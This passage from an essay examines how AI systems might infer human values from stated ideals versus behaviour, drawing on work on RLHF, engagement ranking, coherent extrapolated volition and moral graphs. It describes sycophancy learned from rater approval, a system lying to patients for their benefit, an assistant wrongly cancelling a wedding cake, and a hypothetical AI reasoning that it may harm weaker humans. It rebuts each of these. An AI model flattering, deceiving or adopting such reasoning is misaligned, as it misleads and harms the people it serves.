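Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to generate anyway. The third also points to a more general difficulty. If a sensible explanation is that she wants to stop snacking but gives in to temptation, another is that she has the opposite wants and acts on them in the opposite way, which produces the same behaviour. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program, so an observer can't use simplicity to work out whether she wants to snack or to stop.

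These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but their support for this is informal, such as the observation that people disagree about what is rational. The point about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

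Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is helpful but slightly misleading, because whether the office worker wants to stop snacking is a fact about her, even if it is hard to establish from her behaviour. An observer who established it would still face Hume's question of whether she ought to stop.

To get any further, an observer has to add assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because she has strong cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting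 him win, and expect to lose because he looks so confident. She makes the same move in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Looking at how she reached her decision could reveal which goal she had, but only if the observer knew what each part of her thinking stood for.

A natural assumption is that someone who calmly calls her own habit a lapse is probably right, which would let the office worker's words count as evidence of her values. This is still an assumption, because making a statement is also behaviour, and a hypocrite might make the same statement. Engineers who leave her words out are also making an assumption, that she wants whatever she does most often, and in her case that seems the worse assumption.

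### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies have often built their ranking systems on much the same assumption. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably infer that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move the bowl.

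In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each user. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self is still interested. There is also a probability *p* that impulse carries the user on to the next item regardless, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". An item is worth *v* on average while the reflective self is interested, and nothing afterwards. Viewing it always costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives:

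- expected number of items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table uses invented values of *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
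| 0.91 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

The operators of a platform that measured only viewing would see improvement as moreishness rose to 0.9, and wouldn't understand why their keenest users then suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. With these numbers, users view 20 items at that level. If the platform had instead made its content interesting for longer, by raising *q* to 0.95 with no moreishness, users would also have viewed 20 items, but with a benefit of 20.

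The platform in this model tries to benefit its users but fails because it misreads their conduct, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to solve the problem. Whether people come back should be a better measure of what they value than how long they stay, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to visit.

Kleinberg and colleagues say they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is plausible when the choice is about eating potato chips. It isn't always safe, since Huckleberry Finn's reflective self wanted to turn Jim in.

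Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap on a real platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The system ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether the person would reply to a tweet or linger on it. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

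Overall, participants rated the tweets the system picked slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it picked lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. In earlier experiments at Twitter, people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with the most recent tweets first.

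Engagement seems to carry a little information about what people want to see, at least on average, but for politics it pointed the wrong way. The differences in ratings are small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The study also covers the ranking system as it was in early 2023.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by what people said they wanted to see, keeping each person's top ten of the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side barely changed. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents, since the ranking system had already picked about half of the rated tweets for engagement. Even so, participants were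 saying which tweets they wanted to see, which is different from professing an ideal, and some may also have believed that people should listen to their opponents.

A system that acts on its conclusions can also change the conduct it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people like the products. An assistant that concluded the office worker likes biscuits might leave a plate of them on her desk. If she then snacked 9 times in 10, the noisy-choice model's estimate would rise from 1.39 to 2.20, even though she wanted to stop as much as before.

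### Training on approval

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward function to their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. Picking an answer is an action, like the office worker's taking a biscuit, and engineers often fit the reward function using a similar noisy-choice rule. If raters chose an answer that agreed with them over a correct one in 60 comparisons out of 100, the reward function would score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the chatbot would learn to favor agreement over correctness.

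Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that something like this happens in practice. They cite a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that models trained for approval learn to agree with users whom they should correct, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. According to Kazeev and Phan, people say they want accurate and honest AI, but in the moment they reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when a correction threatens their beliefs or status. The paper cites no survey of what people say they want, though probably few people would ask for a chatbot that misleads them.

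Kazeev and Phan also describe a different cause, unrelated to vanity. When a question is beyond a rater's expertise, the rater may judge an answer by how fluent, confident and long it is. Such a rater wants the correct answer but can't recognise it. Asking raters to reflect on what they really want might reduce flattery, but it wouldn't help a rater who can't tell good legal advice from bad. Judging that advice would take experts, or checks on how it turned out.

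Researchers, too, often seem to use choices as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most relied heavily on "preferences" without defining "values". It traces the habit to revealed preference theory in economics. The sample probably exaggerates how common the habit is, because it was drawn from papers citing four influential ones, at least three of which were about training AI on human feedback. A paper can also use preferences as data without claiming that they are all there is to values, but readers can't easily tell whether it makes that claim if it never says what values are.

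### Aligning AI to aspirations

Kazeev and Phan propose that developers should align AI to people's aspirations instead of their revealed preferences. They argue that revealed preferences often reproduce the problems people say they want to escape, such as corruption, and that an AI system that adopted those preferences would help perpetuate those problems. In their view, AI should aim at competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a "floor". Above it, AI may adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

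This works well against flattery, because a chatbot that must be accurate can't earn a higher score by agreeing with a false belief. Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system judged only by results might learn to lie to people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. They therefore treat honesty as a requirement that no benefit can override.

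Some of their evidence involves the mistake they warn against. Under the heading of values that most people hold, they report that about nine in ten people surveyed in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. But saying that a practice is common doesn't mean approving of it. They also report a more relevant finding, that fewer than half of those surveyed in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe was never justifiable. Even so, the rest may still think it is nearly always wrong.

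Kazeev and Phan answer several objections, including the commercial one that users may prefer a chatbot that flatters them. They reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect and that present market conditions may not last. Their reply shows that companies have some reason to resist flattery, but not that a company that resisted it would keep its customers. They concede elsewhere that people will drop an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch.

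A more serious objection is that combining everyone's preferences at least gives everyone a say, whereas somebody has to choose the aspirations. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, so a fair procedure can produce bad norms. That is true, but it doesn't show who should choose instead. They add that training on preferences isn't democratic either, since it reflects whichever raters a company hired. This second reply is a tu quoque. It may weaken the claim that preference training is more democratic, but it doesn't make the floor any more legitimate.

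Critics may also say that the floor is a Western list presented as a universal one. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but argue that each item can be judged by something other than people's preferences. Accuracy, for example, can be judged by the facts, and competence by results. This is a good reason to think that a system can be checked against the floor without a poll. But the facts can show only whether an answer is accurate, not how much accuracy should matter when a dying patient would rather not hear the prognosis. Kazeev and Phan concede that choosing such standards is itself "tradition-bound", and say that AI researchers have already accepted them in practice, which means that AI researchers make the choice, at least at first.

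Kazeev and Phan could avoid this problem if nearly everyone needed the floor, whatever else they wanted. They do argue that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules are preconditions for almost any set of goals, but they also say that corrupt elites depend on the opposite: secrecy, manipulated facts and selective enforcement. They want developers to publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it, which is better than leaving it hidden in the choices of raters. But they don't say who would have to give way if the developers disagreed with a challenge.

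Under Kazeev and Phan's rules, an AI system in Huck's place could refuse to answer the men hunting for runaway slaves, but it could not tell them that Jim was white. A refusal might well have sent them to look. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem and mainly discuss laws that require false statements. Many people would presumably aspire to an AI that lied to the slave hunters. Others would accept an occasional disaster to have an AI that never lies, and the floor settles this disagreement in their favour.

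The floor also helps less with the office worker than with flattery. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, so the system still has to work out whether her goal is to snack or to stop. The floor doesn't help much with the woman who condemns factory farming and buys sausages either, because an assistant could be accurate, honest and lawful whether it planned her meals around what she says or what she buys.

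### The argument from how people treat weaker creatures

A system that avoided all these mistakes in training could still make a similar one through its own reasoning. People say that the strong should not mistreat the weak, but their treatment of animals suggests otherwise. An AI system more powerful than people might reason as follows.

1. People say it is wrong to make weaker creatures suffer for a small benefit.
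2. They regularly do it anyway, for example by buying factory-farmed meat.
3. What people regularly do shows what they really value.
4. So people's real values permit the strong to make the weak suffer for a small benefit.
5. An AI system should act on people's real values.
6. So an AI system that is stronger than people may make them suffer for a small benefit.

The first two steps are true of many people, but the third is false. It is the principle that actions speak louder than words without Aikin's conditions, and it leaves out weakness of will, ignorance and habit. The experiments in which people attributed less mind to animals raised for meat also count against it, since they suggest that many meat-eaters do care whether creatures with minds suffer.

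How adults treat children is another example. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The two figures count different people, and some parents may think hitting a child is acceptable but not necessary. But a system that inferred adults' values from what happens to children would probably find far more support for hitting them than adults would express.

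Conduct is some evidence of what people value, and a defender of the argument could fall back on that weaker claim. Some people do believe that the strong may use the weak as they like. Alexander Stephens held a view of this kind about race and said so in public. But the argument would then use "real values" in two senses. In the third step, people's real values are whatever explains their behaviour. The fifth step is plausible only if the term refers to values that people would stand by on reflection, and perhaps not even then, since Stephens apparently stood by his. Even a system that correctly found cruelty among human values would need a further reason to act on it.

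The system might skip the claim about values and argue that people have no business holding it to a rule they break themselves. This is the retort "Who are you to blame me?", and it fails for the same reason as when the woman's friend makes it. If the way people treat pigs is wrong, a system that treated people the same way would be doing another wrong. If it is permissible, something must make it so, such as a pig's inability to plan for the future, and the system would have to check whether the same was true of people. Being stronger than someone doesn't make such treatment permissible. Even if people who eat factory-farmed meat lost their standing to complain, the system would also be harming people who have never eaten any, and children too young to have chosen what they eat.

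## AI systems that follow stated ideals and ignore conduct

An engineer worried about these mistakes might build a system that infers people's values only from what they say. It would take the woman at her word about factory farming, and would not conclude from what she eats that she approves of cruelty. If she is weak-willed, she might even be grateful. But people state their ideals briefly, to listeners who can fill in the rest, and a system that has only the statement will often fill in the rest wrongly or not at all.

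An AI system that follows only stated ideals most obviously misses the exceptions people leave unstated. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if he had thought of it. A robot can also obey an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that a robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving. A person would realise that anyone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so.

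Some priorities are hard to put into words. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes three people who could all say they value honesty. One considers how strong her evidence is, another how a listener might misunderstand him, and the third whether her words feel true to her, even when saying them is risky. A system given only the word "honesty" can't determine which kind of honesty its user values, though a week of the user's emails might make that clear.

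People also profess ideals to win approval. According to Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, someone who answers a survey with a slogan such as "Family Values" may only be showing which group they belong to, or abbreviating a complicated view about child welfare. If a man says at a dinner party that he would give his last penny to refugees, an AI assistant with access to his bank account should not start transferring his money to them.

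Enforcing a rule literally can harm the people it was meant to protect. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that apply a ban on slurs so rigidly that they exclude members of minorities who use the words about themselves. In other cases the rule itself is bad. An assistant that held Huckleberry Finn to his stated ideal would have helped him report Jim.

### Family always comes first

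Suppose a baker tells his AI scheduling assistant that family always comes first. He works almost every Saturday, his busiest day, and has missed eleven family lunches in two years because of it. His sister invites him to another lunch next Saturday, when he is due to deliver a wedding cake. Because he said family always comes first, the assistant accepts the invitation and cancels the cake.

The baker and the couple are furious. The assistant could have anticipated this from his record. In those two years he closed the shop on three Saturdays, for his daughter's hospital stay, his father's funeral and his son's graduation. He seems to have meant that no work matters more than his family when they really need him, which is compatible with missing lunches.

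The three closures support this reading, as does his agreement with his wife about Saturdays when they bought the shop. He also collects the children from school every afternoon, because he starts work at three in the morning. He expects his employees to miss the occasional lunch too, so he is not allowing himself something he denies to others. The missed lunches alone would not support this reading, since they would fit equally well with a man who had neglected his family for two years. Treating them as proof of an unstated exception would repeat Taney's mistake about the framers.

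A system that considered only his conduct could do just as badly. He spends 60 hours a week in the bakery and perhaps 25 with his family, so it might conclude that work comes first and schedule deliveries during the next funeral. Hours are a poor measure of priority, partly because he works to support his family. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues point out that when people put their careers before their relationships, their choices look the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

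The baker's pattern would be much harder to defend if an experienced employee had offered to run the shop on Saturdays, the baker had refused without being able to say why, and his daughter had stopped inviting him to her football matches. Then "family always comes first" might be an ideal he was failing to meet, and an assistant that quietly adjusted it to fit his schedule would make the failure easier to ignore.

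The assistant can tell him that the lunch clashes with the cake and ask which he wants to keep, without first working out which man he is. Answering takes him a few seconds, whereas a cancelled wedding cake is hard to put right. Asking about every clash would soon become tiresome, though, so an assistant still needs a way to learn from what he has already said and done.

### Comparing instructions with choices

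Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent can better predict people's next choices from their words or from their past choices. The 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. A lottery here is a set of possible payments with a probability for each. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. They had a reason to write good instructions because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus.

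Ellis and Huang then set up two agents for each subject, both using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the subject's 13 choices and the other received the written instructions. The subjects then chose one option from each of 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang counted how many of these choices each agent had predicted.

| Information given to the agent | Later choices predicted |
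|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between "easy" pairs | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 74% and 71% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half a choice per person. Both agents improved only modestly on one that knew nothing about the subject. The more practical result is that an agent needed only two choices to match the written instructions, if they came from the harder pairs or from those designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. An agent given two easy choices did worse, probably because one lottery in an easy pair was so clearly better that nearly everyone chose it.

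Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse because subjects found their preferences hard to describe. The descriptions Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, which shows that the information can be put into words. But Claude inferred its descriptions from the choices, and they averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. So the result doesn't show that the subjects could have written anything similar.

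Choices had the greatest advantage over instructions for people whose preferences didn't follow the standard theory. For example, someone might prefer a certain payment to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger payment to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, so the theory implies that she should choose the same way both times. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and that of the agent with choices by 2.6. People with such preferences may not know they have them, and would then have trouble describing them to an agent.

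The averages also hide large differences between people. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of subjects, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects had to decide which kind of information to give an agent acting for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better kind, which is not clearly better than chance. So a developer can't solve the problem just by letting users decide whether an assistant should follow their instructions or their past choices.

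This experiment doesn't show that choices reveal what people endorse. No subject had professed a moral ideal about lotteries, and few people would feel that they had betrayed themselves by taking a gamble. Ellis and Huang also judge the agents by how well they predict the subjects' later choices, so if a subject made the same mistake in both halves, the agent given her earlier choices would get credit for predicting it.

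Suppose the woman eats factory-farmed meat at 9 of her next 13 lunches. An agent that knew her habits and predicted meat every time would be right 69% of the time, while one that believed her ideal and predicted lentils every time would be right 31% of the time. The first agent would be better at predicting her lunches, but if she wishes she could stop eating meat, it might be much worse at ordering lunch for her. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases in which words and choices diverge because people favour the present or want to look good, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

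### Words and acts as evidence with different errors

If both sources are informative and both can mislead, a system could use them together, and an agent that receives both already has to weigh them somehow. Ellis and Huang found that when the two sources led to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. They suggest that differences in training may explain the gap. Users are unlikely to know that their assistant has such a tendency, and neither figure shows which source deserved more trust.

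Jeon and colleagues make the weighing explicit by treating instructions, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices that each give evidence about a single reward function. For each choice, the robot considers what else the person could have said or done and how much reward each option would have led to. Jeon and colleagues use the same noisy-choice model as in the office worker's case, except that they multiply an option's reward by a number, β, instead of dividing it by a noise parameter. A higher β therefore means that the person picks the better option more reliably, and each kind of evidence can have its own β. To combine several pieces of evidence, the robot multiplies their probabilities, which assumes that the pieces are independent once the reward function is fixed.

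Suppose a system starts with even odds that avoiding factory-farmed meat is worth 1 unit more to the woman than eating it, rather than 1 unit less. Under this model, a choice in favour of avoiding it multiplies the odds of the first possibility by e^β, and a choice in favour of eating it divides them by e^β. She says once that eating the meat is wrong, and the system treats this as a choice in favour of avoiding it, with a β of 3. She then eats it at eight meals out of ten. Which possibility the system ends up favouring depends on how reliable it rates her meals as evidence of what she values.

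| β for meals | Probability that she would rather avoid the meat |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 5% |

The ten meals don't determine which row is right. Choosing a β is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed are unavoidable.

Like the calculation about her sincerity, this one treats every meal as independent evidence, which is misleading if the same temptation causes all her lapses. A low β hides this weakness but doesn't fix it. If she goes on in the same way for 100 meals, the top row's 86% falls to about 0.01%, although neither her ideal nor her habits have changed. Likewise, if she condemns factory farming fifty times to colleagues who admire her for it, the system shouldn't count fifty independent statements.

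Assigning different amounts of noise to words and acts is therefore not enough. A better model would also include a term for temptation, as in the office worker's case, and another for the wish for approval.

One advantage of the approach is that it accounts for what else the woman could have done. If the canteen serves only meat, she has only one option, so the model gives her lunch a probability of 1 whatever she values, and the system learns nothing from it. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot often has to guess the options. If the system wrongly assumed that the canteen also had lentils, it would treat her lunch as evidence that she preferred meat.

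The system also has to decide what the woman's words refer to. Jeon and colleagues interpret an instruction as the behaviour that fits it, so "avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that miss the rug. The woman's remark to her friend was not an instruction, and it could refer to the dinners she wants an assistant to order or to a law she wants parliament to pass. She might support the law and still want sausages until it comes into force. Jeon and colleagues admit that a robot with the wrong model of a person can learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

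### The people we wished we were

By combining the evidence, a system could at best learn what the woman values now. In the 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should aim at what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". He also wrote that the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

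Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his words and his choice but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but makes up another reason, saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of hatred one day. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his decision. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even though Fred sincerely decided on it.

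The woman's case looks similar if her lapses come from weakness of will. She wishes she were someone who could walk past the sausages, so her volition is not to eat them. A later summary of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, makes this clearer because it describes people as they would be with better self-control. If she has misread a label, knowing more would correct the mistake. If she condemns factory farming only to impress her colleagues, her volition might well be to eat the sausages, unless learning about pigs changed her mind.

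This pattern of answers seems right, but it depends on how the AI idealises the person's preferences. Yudkowsky calls the procedure a "dynamic" and openly leaves it undefined. He jokes that someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, interpret the movements of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition. More realistically, an AI could let the woman know more by giving her statistics about farms, which might leave her unmoved, or by showing her hours of film from a slaughterhouse, which might overwhelm her. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem for idealised preferences in general. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and a person's preferences don't settle it.

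The wish to be a different person is harder for an AI to follow. Some days the woman wishes she had the strength to give up meat, and other days she wishes she could enjoy a sausage without worrying. An AI could make her more like either of these people. Huck thought he was too weak to do right, so making him the person he wished he were might have made him able to turn Jim in. Knowing more might have changed his mind about slavery first, but then the outcome would depend on which improvement the AI made first.

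One of Yudkowsky's partial answers is that the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish it to, but this raises the question of which version of them gets to decide, as Frankfurt's higher-order desires did. His more useful answer is to have the AI measure how unpredictable an extrapolation is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. When the result is too chaotic, the AI should stop and ask a programmer instead of guessing. It should also require much more agreement to do something on people's behalf than to prevent something they would regret. This would make a bad extrapolation less dangerous, though it wouldn't show which extrapolation was right.

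The proposal is also for all of humankind, and Arbital describes it as suitable only for someone extremely confident of being able to align an advanced AI with complicated goals. Pigs would count only as far as people's extrapolated wishes included them. Yudkowsky gives nearly the opposite advice for ordinary life. A helpful person should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering with them "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Present-day assistants seem closer to this helper than to the AI in his proposal. An assistant could fairly tell the woman that her "farm fresh" sausages come from a factory farm, but it shouldn't replace them with lentils on the grounds that a wiser version of her would be pleased.

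### Asking people about the conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes, because an AI watches what they do and simulates what they might want. That is not quite fair to Yudkowsky, whose AI might examine a person's beliefs and hopes directly. But Klingefjord and colleagues are right that people would find the result hard to check. They prefer to ask people what they care about and write down the answers where everyone can inspect them.

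Asking people directly for their values tends to produce slogans, so Klingefjord and colleagues ask about choices instead. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what she values.

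Klingefjord and colleagues had 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation, talk to a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant said what a system like ChatGPT should consider when answering one of three difficult questions. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. If a participant replied with a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for doing so and what that person would pay attention to. It then summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. The researchers report that 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

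Participants then read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with something else that matters. The participants' answers formed a "moral graph" of 85 values, with 100 links pointing from less wise values to wiser ones.

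Once the woman had said "it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat", such a chatbot would ask what she looks for when she chooses dinner, and when she last turned the meat down. She might say that she thinks about what the animal went through, but that at her mother's table she also thinks about not making her mother feel judged. From these answers, an assistant would know to order lentils when she eats alone and not to interfere with Sunday lunch at her mother's. Someone else might offer a wiser value that balances the two, such as telling her mother about her diet early enough for them to plan a meal together. The baker could likewise explain which family occasions he would close the shop for.

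This takes conduct into account, but only as people remember and describe it. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that it is hard to fake a value in this way, because people learn what to pay attention to only by living by the value. That should screen out some slogans, but a hypocrite who turned down a burger once could still describe that occasion well. The interview also filters out whatever a person regards as merely instrumental. If the woman thinks of price and convenience that way, they won't appear on her card, though they may explain most of her shopping. Her card could then be an accurate record of her ideals and a poor guide to what she would put up with, so the assistant should still check it against what she does.

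About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. But these figures measure satisfaction, not whether the cards match how people live or whether the "wiser" values really are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories and make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and that the method may work less well in countries with very different cultures.

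Edelman and colleagues, who include the earlier paper's three authors, extend the idea to AI assistants that would look after a person's values over time. When a user says she wants to live healthily, such an assistant would ask whether she cares about enjoying exercise or about living as long as possible. It would also record why she holds a value. If it had recorded that the woman avoids factory-farmed pork because pigs suffer, it could reasonably warn her about eggs from caged hens, which a list of forbidden meats would not cover. Edelman and colleagues say this approach is still mostly theoretical, and warn that a system that relies on text may mistake its own suggestions for a user's values when the user just accepts them. The same could happen in an interview if the woman approved a card because it made her sound thoughtful.

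### What developers have published

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", and that Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. Anthropic also warns that rigidly following rules can lead to poor outcomes when the rules don't serve their purpose. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when that isn't in the person's interest.

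These statements fit the baker's case fairly well. An assistant that asked him before cancelling the wedding cake would be treating him as an adult rather than naively following an instruction. The woman's case is less clear. Caring about her deeper intentions might mean reminding her of her ideal, but respecting her judgment might mean ordering the sausages she asks for. It would help to know whether she had ever asked for reminders.

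OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revised it on 18 August 2026, and the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that the changes include clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That could matter if the woman orders sausages because she believes they came from a small farm. It matters less if she knows where they came from and wants them anyway. None of the changes described in the release notes is a rule for choosing between a user's considered values and what she wants at the moment.

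If the woman has asked her assistant to help her give up factory-farmed meat, it can remind her of that when she orders sausages, and then order them if she still wants them. If she has only condemned factory farming in conversation, the assistant could ask once whether she would like such reminders. Her answer might be another attempt to look good, or she might give it in a moment of weakness, but she would at least know what the assistant was relying on and could change her answer later.
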